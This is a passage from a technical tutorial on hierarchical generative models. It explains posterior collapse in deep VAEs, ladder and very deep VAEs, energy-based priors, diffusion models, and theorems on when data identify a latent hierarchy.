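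$$z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because $\mu$ and $\sigma$ appear directly in this formula, the training algorithm can calculate how a small change to either network would affect the ELBO, and it adjusts both networks to raise it. In the Helmholtz machine, by contrast, the sleep phase trained the encoder on a different objective.

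### One KL term per layer

Let $z$ stand for all the layers together. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

$$\log p(x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\left[\frac{p(x, z)}{q(z \mid x)}\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\left[\log\frac{p(x, z)}{q(z \mid x)}\right].$$

The right-hand side is the ELBO. To split it up by layer, we write both distributions from the top down. The model is already in that form, and the chain rule of probability lets us write any encoder in the same way:

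$$q(z \mid x) = q(z_L \mid x)\prod_{l=1}^{L-1} q(z_l \mid z_{>l}, x),$$

where $z_{>l}$ stands for all the layers above layer $l$. Pairing each factor of the encoder with the model's factor for the same layer gives

$$\text{ELBO} = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log p(x \mid z_1)\right] - \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathbb{E}_q\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z_l \mid z_{>l}, x)\,\|\,p(z_l \mid z_{l+1})\right)\right].$$

For the top layer, the second distribution is the prior $p(z_L)$. Each KL term is the number of extra bits needed to set a layer to suit this input instead of drawing it from the distribution given by the layer above.

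An upper layer adds its own KL term but can reduce the KL term of the layer below by predicting that layer better. In the earlier example of two units that agree in 90% of cases, the parent adds 0.873 bits and removes 1.404. If a top layer would add more bits than it removes, the ELBO is higher when the layer's posterior equals its prior. The layer then has a KL term of zero and carries no information about the input, which is called posterior collapse.

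Collapse is the right result if the units below are already independent, because a parent can't reduce the bits needed to encode them. But it can also happen when a parent could reduce them substantially. Suppose that early in training, the parent's state is unrelated to the two units. The decoder's best prediction is then a 50% chance for each unit, whatever the parent's state. With that decoder, any information the encoder puts into the parent adds bits without reducing the number needed for the units. Neither network can raise the ELBO by changing alone, so the pair can stay at 2 bits when 1.469 is possible.

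A weak connection barely helps. If each unit copies the parent with probability 0.55 instead of 0.947, even a perfect encoder saves only 0.011 of the available 0.531 bits. A slightly inaccurate encoder could easily lose more than that.

Sønderby, Raiko and colleagues (2016), in *Ladder Variational Autoencoders*, trained a VAE with five layers of 64, 32, 16, 8 and 4 units on MNIST digits. Every layer above the second collapsed onto its prior. Units that switched off early in training stayed off. The ELBO on test images was no better with several layers than with one.

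### The redundancy theorem

In *Learning Hierarchical Features from Generative Models*, Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017) prove that if training succeeds completely, a model in which each layer depends only on the layer directly above can generate data without any layer above $z_1$.

Let $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ be the distribution of the data. The proof starts by rewriting the average ELBO as

$$-H(p_{\text{data}}) - \mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{data}}(x)\,\|\,p(x)\right) - \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\right)\right].$$

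Neither divergence can be negative, so the average ELBO can't exceed $-H(p_{\text{data}})$, and it reaches this value only if both divergences are zero. Then the model generates exactly the data distribution and the encoder computes the exact posterior.

Suppose we draw $z_1$ from the encoder for a real input $x$, then draw a new input $x'$ from $p(x \mid z_1)$. Because the encoder is exact, $x$ and $z_1$ have the model's joint distribution $p(x, z_1)$. Since $x'$ is drawn from the model's conditional distribution for the same $z_1$, the pair $(x', z_1)$ has this joint distribution too, so $x'$ has the same distribution as the data.

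Repeating the two steps therefore leaves the data distribution unchanged. If the procedure is also ergodic, which roughly means that it can eventually reach any input from any other, it converges to the data distribution from any starting point. Neither step uses $z_2$ or any layer above it.

We can run this procedure on the chest clinic, leaving tuberculosis aside. The data record whether each patient is short of breath, $z_1$ represents the other two diseases, and $z_2$ represents smoking. We start with a group of patients who are all short of breath, draw each patient's diseases from the posterior, and then draw a new symptom given those diseases. After one round, 72% of the patients are short of breath, and after two rounds, 58%. The figure settles at 43%, the true rate across the clinic, without our needing to know which patients smoke.

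But the procedure still depends on smoking, because the posterior over the diseases depends on how often they occur across the clinic, separately and together. The model gets those rates by averaging over smokers and non-smokers, so an exact encoder already accounts for the upper layer.

### How far the theorem reaches

The same proof applies to a VAE with a single latent layer. Alternately sampling $x$ and $z_1$ reproduces the data distribution without using the prior $p(z_1)$, even though the prior was part of the ELBO that trained the encoder and decoder. In a deeper model, the upper layers are the prior on $z_1$. The theorem shows that sampling doesn't need this prior if the encoder is perfect, but the prior may still matter for learning.

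The assumptions are also demanding. Real encoders only approximate the posterior, and their errors can build up from round to round. Even if the procedure is ergodic, it may move too slowly to be useful. If $z_1$ identifies the input almost exactly, each round returns nearly the same picture. With a 1% chance per round of switching to a different digit, the first switch would take 100 rounds on average.

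Many deep VAEs also have skip connections, which let the data and each layer depend directly on all the layers above. Zhao and colleagues extend the theorem to these models, but the procedure then alternates between the data and all the layers together. It needs the upper layers, but no longer needs the distributions that connect one layer to the next.

Most importantly, the theorem is only about what sampling requires, and a layer that isn't required can still represent something real. Smoking is redundant in this sense even though it is the true common cause of the two diseases. Zhao and colleagues conclude that maximising the ELBO conflicts with efficient representation, because the optimum implies some redundancy. But a perfectly trained model of the true hierarchy would be redundant too, so we can't use the theorem to judge whether a learned upper layer is meaningful.

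The Ermon Group's blog post of the same title, *Learning Hierarchical Features from Generative Models*, also notes that many studies had found that stacking improves the ELBO, but only one had clearly shown that the layers learn a hierarchy of features. This lack of evidence is a better reason for doubt than the theorem.

### What Gaussian layers rule out

Zhao and colleagues also argue that the form of the conditional distributions restricts the features a layer can learn. At the optimum, the encoder and the model agree on how each layer varies given the layers above. If the model makes $p(z_l \mid z_{l+1})$ Gaussian, the lower features must therefore have a single-peaked Gaussian distribution for every setting of the upper ones. The parts of an object often do not vary this way, because a part may come in several distinct versions with nothing in between.

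For example, some people write a 7 with a bar through the stem. Suppose the upper layer specifies only "seven" and one lower unit indicates whether there is a bar. The unit is near 1 for sevens with a bar and near −1 for sevens without, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each value. If the two kinds are equally common, the best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. Of the draws from this Gaussian, 38% fall between −0.5 and 0.5, where there are almost no real sevens. Because of the poor fit, encoding the unit takes 2.3 more bits per seven on average.

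A VAE can avoid this penalty in two ways. The upper layer can specify whether there is a bar as well as which digit to draw, moving that detail up the hierarchy, as with the size of a bicycle's wheels. Or the encoder can spread the sevens over a single bell curve, with the barred ones on the positive side, and the decoder can draw a bar whenever the unit is positive. The layer is then Gaussian, although the pictures still fall into two groups. So Gaussian layers restrict how a hierarchy can arrange its features more than they restrict which data it can fit.

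### Idle layers at the bottom

Zhao and colleagues trained a three-layer VAE with factorised Gaussian layers on MNIST and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. They first generated MNIST digits by alternating between the data and the bottom layer. The digits looked about as good as samples from the whole model, which is consistent with the theorem.

They then kept the noise $\epsilon$ fixed in two of the layers and redrew it in the third. Redrawing it in the top layer changed almost everything about the image, while redrawing it in either lower layer changed very little. They saw no notable hierarchy of features on either dataset, though they judged this by eye.

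The theorem makes the upper layers redundant, but the layers that did nothing were the lower ones. Both can be true, as the table shows for two stacks with one unit per layer. In each stack, the top unit $z_2$ has mean 0 and variance 1.

| Stack | How the model draws $z_1$ | Variance of $z_1$ due to $z_2$ | Variance due to its own noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle upper layer | $z_1 = \epsilon_1$ | 0% | 100% |
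| Idle lower layer | $z_1 = 0.995\,z_2 + 0.1\,\epsilon_1$ | 99% | 1% |

In both stacks, $z_1$ has the same Gaussian distribution, so with the same decoder the two stacks generate the same data and have the same likelihood. The theorem applies to both, because the data depend on the latent variables only through $z_1$. But in the second stack, $z_1$ adds almost nothing to what it receives from $z_2$, so redrawing its noise hardly changes the image. The theorem concerns the total information in a layer, whereas the experiment measured how much the layer adds to those above it.

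A KL term of zero at the top layer means that the layer carries no information about the input. At a lower layer, it means that the layer adds no information about the input beyond what the layers above carry, though it may still contain a complete copy of what they represent.

Both stacks have the same likelihood, so the details of training must determine which one a VAE learns. The upper layers went unused in Sønderby and colleagues' plain VAE, while the lower layers went unused in Zhao and colleagues' model. One difference is that Zhao and colleagues introduced the KL penalty gradually, to encourage the model to use its latent variables early in training. They didn't test whether this caused the variation to collect at the top.

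### Ladder inference

Sønderby and colleagues tried to keep the upper layers in use without changing the model that generates the data. In the standard encoder, information about the input reaches the fifth layer only through noisy samples of the four layers below. Their ladder VAE first runs an upward pass without any sampling, which gives each unit an estimate $\hat\mu$ with variance $\hat\sigma^2$. It then samples from the top down, combining this estimate with the mean $\mu_p$ and variance $\sigma_p^2$ that the layer above predicts:

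$$\mu_q = \frac{\hat\mu/\hat\sigma^2 + \mu_p/\sigma_p^2}{1/\hat\sigma^2 + 1/\sigma_p^2}, \qquad \sigma_q^2 = \frac{1}{1/\hat\sigma^2 + 1/\sigma_p^2}.$$

For example, if the input suggests a value of 2 with variance 0.25 and the layer above predicts 0 with variance 1, the combined estimate has a mean of 1.6 and a variance of 0.2. Predictive coding balances the same two influences through repeated updates instead of a single calculation. The encoder also has less to learn, because it only has to correct the model's current predictions.

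They combined ladder inference with batch normalisation, which rescales the activity inside the networks, and warm-up. Warm-up multiplies the KL terms by a weight that rises from 0 to 1 over the first 200 of 2,000 passes through the MNIST data, so that units can become useful before the penalty switches them off. The table shows the log-likelihood, in nats (1.44 bits each), on test images from OMNIGLOT, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Higher is better.

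| Layers | Plain VAE | With batch normalisation | With warm-up as well | Ladder VAE with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −111.21 | −105.62 | −104.51 | – |
| 2 | −110.58 | −105.51 | −102.61 | −102.63 |
| 3 | −111.26 | −106.09 | −102.52 | −102.18 |
| 5 | −110.46 | −105.45 | −102.48 | −102.11 |

In the five-layer model, the two training methods gained 8 nats and ladder inference added only 0.4. On NORB, a set of photographs of toys, adding layers beyond the third did not improve any model.

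Ladder inference helped more on MNIST, where its best ELBO was −85.23 nats, compared with −87.49 for the best ordinary VAE. A closer estimate of the true log-likelihood is −82.12 for the ladder model and −82.74 for the ordinary VAE. So only about a quarter of the improvement in the ELBO comes from a better model of the digits, and the rest comes from a more accurate posterior.

The effect on the features is clearer. The ladder VAE used all five layers on MNIST, and in plots of each layer's activity, images of the same digit formed tighter groups in the higher layers. The grouping was clearest in the top layer, which had only four units and was trained without labels. Ladder inference improved both the likelihood and the features, although the evidence for the features comes only from plots of whole layers.

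### Skip connections

Ladder inference didn't keep all the layers in use in much deeper stacks. In *BIVA*, Maaløe, Fraccaro and colleagues (2019) trained a 15-layer ladder VAE on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and found that it used only its lowest seven layers. When they added skip connections, all 15 layers became active. Their full model, BIVA, also adds random units to the encoder's upward pass, so the units of an upper layer can be dependent in the posterior.

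| Model | Layers | Parameters | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder VAE | 15 | 72 million | 3.60 |
| Ladder VAE with skip connections | 15 | 73 million | 3.41 |
| Ladder VAE with skip connections | 29 | 120 million | 3.45 |
| BIVA | 15 | 103 million | 3.12 |

Each image has 3,072 colour values, or dimensions, so the skip connections save about 580 bits per image. Nearly doubling the number of layers doesn't help, which suggests BIVA's further gain comes from its more flexible encoder and not just from depth.

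Maaløe and colleagues tested what the upper layers had learned by inferring only those layers from an image and sampling the lower ones from the model's own predictions. They then calculated how many bits per dimension it would take to encode the image. The table compares the results for CIFAR-10 test images with those for images of house numbers, which the model was not trained on.

| Layers inferred from the image | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
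|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 3.12 | 2.28 |
| Top six | 20.93 | 26.76 |
| Top four | 35.34 | 58.82 |
| Top two | 79.36 | 121.04 |

When the model uses every layer, the unfamiliar house numbers take fewer bits to encode than the familiar kind of photograph, because local details dominate the score. When it uses only the upper layers, the house numbers take more bits. The upper layers must therefore represent something specific to the kind of image in the training data, although the test doesn't show whether that is objects or, say, typical arrangements of colour. The upper layers also specify very little of the image, since storing the colour values without any model would take only 8 bits per dimension.

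BIVA improved the likelihood, and some evidence suggests that its upper layers learned useful features. But a layer can be active with little visible effect. Cui, Wu and Han (2023), in *Learning Hierarchical Features with Joint Latent Space Energy-Based Prior*, trained a six-layer BIVA on MNIST and redrew the noise in two layers at a time. Only redrawing the top two layers produced major changes in the digits, so the hierarchy looked much like the one that Zhao and colleagues had criticised.

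### Very deep stacks

*Very Deep VAEs Generalize Autoregressive Models and Can Outperform Them on Images* (Child, 2020) trained VAEs with up to 78 layers. To separate the effect of depth from that of size, Child took a network of 41 million parameters and arranged its units into different numbers of successive layers. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, the loss was 4.30 bits per dimension with 3 layers, 3.98 with 24 and 3.95 with 48. Going from 3 to 24 layers therefore reduced the loss by about 980 bits per image, and going from 24 to 48 reduced it by about 90.

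A 45-layer model with less than half as many parameters as BIVA reached 2.87 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.12 for BIVA. Child found no posterior collapse in the final design, even without warm-up. But with a different method of enlarging the images between layers, the network could leave its lowest-resolution layers unused, so whether a layer is used may depend on a seemingly minor choice.

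The paper's theory also shows why a high likelihood is weak evidence of good features. An autoregressive model predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. A VAE with one layer per dimension can do the same if each layer copies one colour value and predicts it from the values in the layers above. This VAE could have a high likelihood even though its latent variables are just a copy of the data.

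In Child's networks trained on 256 × 256 pixel photographs of faces, the low-resolution upper layers almost completely determined the face's global appearance, although they contained less than 1% of the latent variables. Child showed this by inferring those layers from a photograph and sampling the remaining layers from the model's predictions.

The design favours this division between global and local features, because the upper layers have the lowest resolution and fine detail is easier to represent in the lower layers. The network benefited from having more of its layers at high resolution, where they describe details and textures. Great depth clearly improved the likelihood, and the upper layers represented the overall image, but Child didn't try to identify what individual units represent.

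### Network depth instead of stacked priors

Zhao and colleagues proposed a different kind of hierarchy. Their variational ladder autoencoder (VLAE) has no layer that predicts another. All its latent units are independent in the prior, as in a VAE with a single layer, but they enter the decoder at different depths:

$$h_L = f_L(z_L), \qquad h_l = f_l(h_{l+1}, z_l),$$

where each $f_l$ is a small network and a last network turns $h_1$ into the image. The units in $z_1$ therefore pass through only a few steps of computation before they affect the image, and those in $z_L$ pass through the whole decoder. The encoder mirrors this arrangement. Zhao and colleagues assume that abstract features need more computation to infer and to draw, so they expect these to collect in $z_L$.

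In a version with three levels of two units each, trained on MNIST, changing the bottom level changed the thickness of the strokes, the middle level changed the digit's width and tilt, and the top level mostly changed which digit appeared. In a four-level version trained on house numbers, the levels from bottom to top represented colour, variations in a digit's shape, the digit itself, and the general structure of the image. On photographs of celebrities, they represented, in the same order, background colour, skin and hair colour, identity, and pose.

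People can recognise these features and change them separately, which the three-layer VAE didn't allow. But the prior makes the levels independent, so no level helps predict another. In the data, width and identity are related, because 1 is usually narrow and 0 is usually wide. Zhao and colleagues note that when the middle level makes the digits wide, the model draws more zeros than ones. The decoder represents the relation that the prior can't, so the top level doesn't control the digit's identity alone.

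The VLAE was designed to improve features rather than likelihood, and the evidence for it consists of pictures. It also shows that a model can have levels of abstraction without upper units that explain what the lower units have in common.

### An energy-based prior over all layers

Cui and colleagues kept the VLAE's encoder and decoder and replaced its independent prior with

$$p(z) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(f(z_1, \ldots, z_L)\right)p_0(z),$$

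where $p_0$ is the independent Gaussian prior, $f$ is a small neural network that receives the units of all the levels at once, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The network gives a higher score to combinations of units that occur together in the data. It can therefore represent that a wide digit is probably a 0, and also that two units on the same level depend on each other.

Training resembles that of a restricted Boltzmann machine. Training raises $f$ for the values that the encoder infers from real images and lowers it for values sampled from the prior. Sampling from this prior takes several dozen steps, each of which moves all the units slightly towards higher probability and adds a little noise.

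Cui and colleagues then trained a separate classifier on each level to see which levels contained information about the image's category. Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on test images.

| Images | Prior | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Independent | 35.7% | 57.9% | 52.1% | – |
| MNIST | Energy-based | 32.6% | 58.3% | 67.6% | – |
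| Fashion-MNIST | Independent | 52.4% | 35.7% | 83.2% | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | Energy-based | 39.3% | 44.8% | 84.3% | – |
| House numbers | Independent | 22.6% | 27.0% | 56.7% | 52.1% |
| House numbers | Energy-based | 21.0% | 25.3% | 30.6% | 86.6% |

With the energy-based prior, accuracy rises with each level on all three datasets. The change from the independent prior is greatest for house numbers, where that prior had divided the digit's identity between the top two levels. These accuracies are better evidence than a selection of pictures that information about the category is concentrated at the top, but they don't show whether the lower levels represent anything a person would name.

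The energy-based prior improved the generated images as well as the features. Cui and colleagues measured the images by their Fréchet Inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for a closer match. It fell from 44.0 to 24.2 for house numbers and from 44.1 to 32.2 for celebrity faces. There is no comparable evidence about likelihood, which is hard to calculate here because it requires $Z$.

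This prior could handle the bicycle from earlier sections, because $f$ can give a low score to wheels that don't fit the frame. But it has no parent unit that stands for "bicycle", and no other single unit represents which parts belong together. That knowledge is in the weights of $f$.

### Diffusion as a hierarchy with a fixed upward path

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, are also hierarchical latent-variable models. Their encoder has nothing to learn. It adds a little noise to the image at each layer:

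$$z_l = \sqrt{1-\beta_l^2}\;z_{l-1} + \beta_l\,\epsilon_l, \qquad z_0 = x,$$

where $\beta_l$ sets the amount of noise. After enough layers, $z_L$ is almost pure noise. The decoder is a neural network that learns to reverse each step, and its training objective comes from the same ELBO, with one KL term per layer.

The encoder's output is fixed in advance, so the encoder can't learn to switch off a layer during training. The top layer is still almost independent of the image, so it has collapsed by design. This does no harm, because the layers below contain progressively more of the image, and the decoder learns to add what is missing at each step.

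Small steps also make Gaussian layers adequate. Reversing a small amount of noise leaves little uncertainty, and what remains is close to a single bell curve. The model then chooses between a 7 with a bar and one without over many steps, each making one version slightly more likely.

Diffusion models also show that the redundancy theorem has little practical significance. If we add the first layer's noise to a photograph of a dog and remove it again, we get almost the same photograph. With a perfect decoder, repeating this would eventually produce every image in the data distribution, but getting from the dog to a car could take impractically long. The model needs the upper layers, which are redundant according to the theorem, to generate a new image from pure noise in a reasonable number of steps.

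A layer in a diffusion model represents whatever a given amount of noise leaves visible. Suppose the noise in each pixel is ten times as strong as the signal. A detail one pixel wide is then lost, but averaging over a region of 100 × 100 pixels makes the noise 100 times weaker, so the region's overall brightness is ten times as strong as the remaining noise. Large features therefore remain visible in higher layers than small ones, and the model generates an image roughly from overall layout to details.

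The noise and the statistics of images determine this ordering, not the model. When the noise is added directly to the pixels, every layer is the same size as the image and each unit is a noisy colour value, so no unit in the upper layers stands for "dog". Any such concept has to be in the network that removes the noise, so researchers who look for concepts in diffusion models have to study how that network behaves. Kong, Chen and colleagues did this when they extracted concept graphs from the image generator Stable Diffusion, and others have done it with data that have a hierarchy built in.

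## Conditions under which data determine the hierarchy

Training can find the true hierarchy only if the data distinguish it from every alternative. A model has identifiability if the distribution of the data fixes its latent variables, apart from harmless changes such as relabelling. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, gives a general definition. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the class of models we are willing to consider, $P_M$ the distribution of the data under model $M$, and $\tau(M)$ the thing we want to know, such as which variables are connected. If $M_0$ is the true model, the data identify $\tau$ when

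$$\{\tau(M) : M \in \mathcal{M},\; P_M = P_{M_0}\} = \{\tau(M_0)\}.$$

The data determine $\tau$ only if all models in the class that produce the same data distribution have the same value of $\tau$. A larger sample gives a better estimate of the distribution, but it can't separate two models that share it. Only a narrower class of models or a different kind of data can do that.

### Two children leave the parent undetermined

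Take the two binary units from earlier sections, which are each on half the time and agree in 90% of cases. Suppose that a hidden parent is also on half the time, and that unit $i$ copies it with probability $r_i$. Write $a_i = 2r_i - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a unit that ignores the parent. The two units then agree with probability

$$\frac{1 + a_1 a_2}{2},$$

so the data fix only the product $a_1 a_2 = 0.8$. The table gives three of the infinitely many solutions, and then adds a third unit that copies the parent as often as the second does.

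| Parent | $r_1$ | $r_2$ and $r_3$ | First unit agrees with second, and with third | Second agrees with third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared equally | 0.947 | 0.947 | 90% | 90% |
| Closer to the first unit | 0.975 | 0.921 | 90% | 85% |
| Identical to the first unit | 1 | 0.9 | 90% | 82% |

With two units, the three parents are indistinguishable. With three, the last column separates them. The products $a_1a_2$, $a_1a_3$ and $a_2a_3$ can all be calculated from the observed agreements, and together they give

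$$a_1^2 = \frac{(a_1a_2)(a_1a_3)}{a_2a_3}.$$

If every pair agrees in 90% of cases, $a_1$ must be 0.894 or −0.894. The negative solution only swaps the parent's "on" and "off" labels.

The third unit must depend on the parent. Otherwise, $a_3$ is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. Many results in this field therefore establish only generic identifiability, which allows exceptions for special parameter values that would arise only by coincidence.

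The calculation also requires a binary parent and no direct connections between the units. A parent with eight states could represent every combination of the three units' values, so it could fit any distribution over them. The first unit could also serve as the parent of the other two if we allowed a direct connection between those two.

In *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models*, Lee and Gu (2025) study binary latent variables whose observed children can follow any type of distribution. They prove that each latent variable needs at least three observed children for the data to determine the model.

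The same ambiguity can arise higher in the hierarchy. In the earlier example with a grandparent above two parents that agree in 80% of cases, a grandparent identical to one of the parents would fit just as well. Even a perfect reconstruction of the two parents wouldn't show which grandparent is correct.

### Independent units can still be the wrong ones

Methods such as β-TCVAE look for units that are independent across the data. Independence rules out many representations, but infinitely many remain when the units are continuous.

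Suppose that two independent Gaussian units, each with mean 0 and variance 1, control the thickness and the slant of a handwritten digit. We can replace them with

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The new units are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. A decoder that reverses this change and then draws the digit as before produces the same images with the same probabilities. But each new unit changes both thickness and slant. The total correlation is zero in both cases, so penalising it doesn't favour the original units over the new ones.

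The argument also works for units that aren't Gaussian. We can stretch the scale of any continuous unit until its distribution is a bell curve, mix the units as above, and then undo the stretching. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that, for any two or more independent continuous units, infinitely many transformations keep the distribution the same while making every new unit depend on every old one. Without further assumptions about the data or the model, no unsupervised method can guarantee finding the original units.

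Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, state the underlying problem for latent variables of any kind. If $\xi$ is any reversible recoding of the latent variables, then

$$x = f(z) + \epsilon = (f \circ \xi^{-1})(\xi(z)) + \epsilon,$$

so the recoded variables and a decoder that undoes the recoding produce the same data. A model becomes identifiable only if we restrict the decoder $f$ or the distribution of $z$ enough to exclude the recodings that matter.

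Discrete units leave fewer recodings to exclude than continuous ones do. Two binary units have four joint states, which can be relabeled in 24 ways. Eight of these only exchange the units or swap "on" and "off". Apart from such changes, the other sixteen give only two new pairs of units. For example, we could replace the second unit with "differs from the first". If the original units are independent and on 30% and 40% of the time, the new unit is on in 40% of cases when the first is off and in 60% when it is on. The new pair is therefore dependent, so requiring independence excludes it in this case.

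Zhang and colleagues note that even an identifiable continuous unit usually has an arbitrary scale, so a value of 2 has no fixed meaning and a threshold for "present" can shift with the scale. A discrete unit's states don't have this problem.

Data may also fail to determine a hierarchy because direct connections within $z_1$ can account for everything that $z_2$ would explain. Lee and Gu point out that replacing the upper layer with such connections leaves the likelihood unchanged, so they don't try to recover upper layers in their general setting. Every result showing that data determine a hierarchy has to limit the connections somehow.

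### Nonlinear hierarchies with pure children

A pure child is a variable with only one parent. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Nonlinear Latent Hierarchical Models*, prove that pure children can make a hierarchy of continuous variables identifiable even if the connections are nonlinear. They make two assumptions about the graph:

- Every latent variable has at least two pure children.
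- No directed path connects two siblings, meaning variables that share a parent.

If two latent variables had exactly the same children, their effects could not be separated. Pure children prevent this. The rule about siblings excludes cases like smoking causing breathlessness both directly and through bronchitis, where it is hard to tell how much of the effect is direct.

The proof starts from a simpler model in which two groups of observed variables share a latent variable $z$ and also have influences of their own, $s_1$ and $s_2$:

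$$v_1 = g_1(z, s_1), \qquad v_2 = g_2(z, s_2).$$

Under their conditions, any model of this form that reproduces the data recovers $z$ up to an invertible change, without mixing in $s_1$ or $s_2$. The full algorithm applies this result one level at a time:

1. Take one observed variable as $v_1$ and all the others as $v_2$. What they share is the parent of $v_1$. Repeat this for every variable.
2. Merge the estimates that predict each other perfectly, because they come from siblings with the same parent.
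3. Look for an estimate that predicts two others but that neither of them can predict alone. It comes from a variable with two parents, so the algorithm splits it.
4. Replace the children with their parents and start again. A parent has to wait until all its children are in the current set.

The method recovers every latent variable up to an invertible change, along with all the connections and their directions. However, a latent variable may contain several numbers, and the theorem allows the invertible change to mix them. If "appearance" covers both colour and texture, the method might recover the pair without separating them.

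Two children are enough here, although the binary example needed three, because Kong, Huang and colleagues also assume that the observed variables determine every latent variable and all the noise. The binary example violates this assumption because the parent's state and whether each unit copied it can combine in eight ways, but two units have only four joint states, so they can't determine the combination. Kong, Huang and colleagues also assume that the connections are smooth and that the parent's influence varies enough across its range.

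In one experiment on artificial data, $x_1$ and $x_2$ had one parent, $x_4$ and $x_5$ had another, and $x_3$ had both. The estimates from variables in the same pair predicted each other with scores of about 0.83 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.55 for variables in different pairs. The estimate from $x_3$ predicted the others with scores of 0.86 to 0.90, but the reverse scores were only 0.52 to 0.55. This pattern matches the theory, but the algorithm relies on perfect predictions, so in practice someone has to decide whether a score such as 0.85 is close enough to 1.

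Kong, Huang and colleagues also analysed about 19,500 responses to each of thirty personality questions, six on each of five traits. Each group of questions that the method formed at the first level came from a single trait, although the method left some questions out. The theorem can't explain this result. If each answer contains its own noise, the thirty answers would have to determine thirty noise values as well as the traits, and thirty numbers can't determine more than thirty in a smooth, reversible way. The method seems to work in at least some cases where its assumptions are false, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

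### Discrete hierarchies

Kong, Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for discrete concepts in images. They write an image as $x = g(d, c)$, where $d$ contains the lowest-level concepts and $c$ contains continuous details such as size and lighting. The concepts in $d$ depend on one another because of further discrete variables above them in the hierarchy.

The first step is to recover $d$. If we hold the concepts fixed and vary the details, the images form a connected surface. The theorem assumes that the image determines both $d$ and $c$, so the surfaces for different concepts can't touch, and we can tell which surface each image belongs to. Sevens with and without a bar would satisfy this if every bar had a minimum length. If the bar could shrink gradually to nothing, the two surfaces would meet, and having a bar would no longer be a discrete concept in the required sense.

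The next step, separating the concepts within $d$, requires that for any two of them, each affects some part of the image that the other doesn't. An ear and an eye usually meet this condition because they occupy different places. A concept such as "cartoon style" violates it because it changes the whole image, including every part that an ear or an eye could change.

Kong, Chen and colleagues use the rank of probability tables to find the variables above $d$. The rank is the number of basic patterns needed to build all the rows of a table. In the earlier example with four units in two pairs, suppose the table's rows are the four joint states of the first pair and its columns are those of the second. The first pair gives information about the second only through its binary parent, so every row is a mixture of two patterns, one for each state of that parent, and the table has rank 2. If we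 instead put one unit from each pair in the rows and the other two in the columns, the rank is 4. We can therefore tell from the ranks which units belong together without observing the parents.

A proof shows that the nonnegative rank of the joint probability table for two groups of observed variables equals the smallest number of states of any set of variables that separates the groups. An existing search algorithm can then assemble the graph from many rank tests. The pure children of each latent variable must jointly have more states than the variable itself, and so must its other neighbours. The conditions also exclude triangles and limit how concepts with several parents can fit into the graph.

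On nine artificial graphs with continuous data, the method's F1 score ranged from 0.93 to 0.98. F1 is 1 for a perfect graph and falls with missing or false connections. The comparison method scored between 0.63 and 0.69, but it could not represent the upper levels.

The theorem doesn't recover every direction. It recovers the graph only up to Markov equivalence, which means that graphs with the same conditional independences count as the same. Ni illustrates this with three variables in a row. If the variables are Gaussian and connected linearly, all of these can produce the same data:

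$$X \to Y \to W, \qquad X \leftarrow Y \to W, \qquad X \leftarrow Y \leftarrow W.$$

Changing $X$ affects $W$ in the first graph but not in the other two. In a tree of latent variables, the conditional independences don't determine which variable is at the top. We can make one of the root's children the new root, put the old root below it, and obtain the same distribution. A variable with two unconnected parents lets us determine the direction of some edges, because its parents become dependent once we know its value, as in explaining away.

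*Deep Discrete Encoders* (Lee and Gu, 2025) studies models with several layers of binary latent variables, similar in form to a deep belief network. Its conditions imply that each layer is smaller than the one below. Conditions of this type usually require two or three pure children per unit, so a layer can have at most half as many units as the one below it.

Several networks from earlier sections are far from satisfying this condition. The top layer of the topic network trained on discussion groups had 51 units, which would need at least 102 units below them, but the fourth layer had only 54. The digit network's layers had 500, 500 and 2,000 units, so they grew towards the top. These networks might still be identifiable, because the conditions are sufficient rather than necessary and were derived for a particular class of models, but the conditions don't guarantee it.

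Requiring pure children is also stricter than necessary for binary models. Lee and Gu replace this requirement with a double triangular condition. For an exam, this means the skills can be ordered so that one question tests only the first skill, another tests the second and perhaps the first, another tests the third and perhaps earlier ones, and so on. A separate set of questions must do the same, possibly with the skills in a different order. In the TOEFL reading test, no question tests only "Synthesize and organize", but the design still meets the condition. The result covers the skills that questions test directly and how they depend on one another, but not any hidden layers above those skills.

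### Using a sequence as extra information

Observations made before, during and after a given moment can provide the additional children by serving as three separate views of the hidden state at that moment. *Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to hierarchies, such as daily, monthly and seasonal weather patterns. In its model, each latent variable depends on variables in its own layer at the previous time step and on variables in the layer above at the current one.

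Li and colleagues' theorem for $L$ latent layers uses $2L + 1$ consecutive observations: the current one, the $L$ before it and the $L$ after it. A three-layer hierarchy therefore needs seven. Given the current state of all the layers, the past, present and future observations are independent, just as three children are independent given their parent. This independence determines the layers jointly. To separate the layers and the units within them, Li and colleagues use the missing connections between layers at different times and assume that the past changes the latent variables in enough different ways.

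The earlier observations must also contain enough information about the later ones, and the later ones must contain enough information about the hidden state. Stock prices or weather records might satisfy these conditions, but unrelated photographs have no sequence to use.

### Which assumptions the data can test

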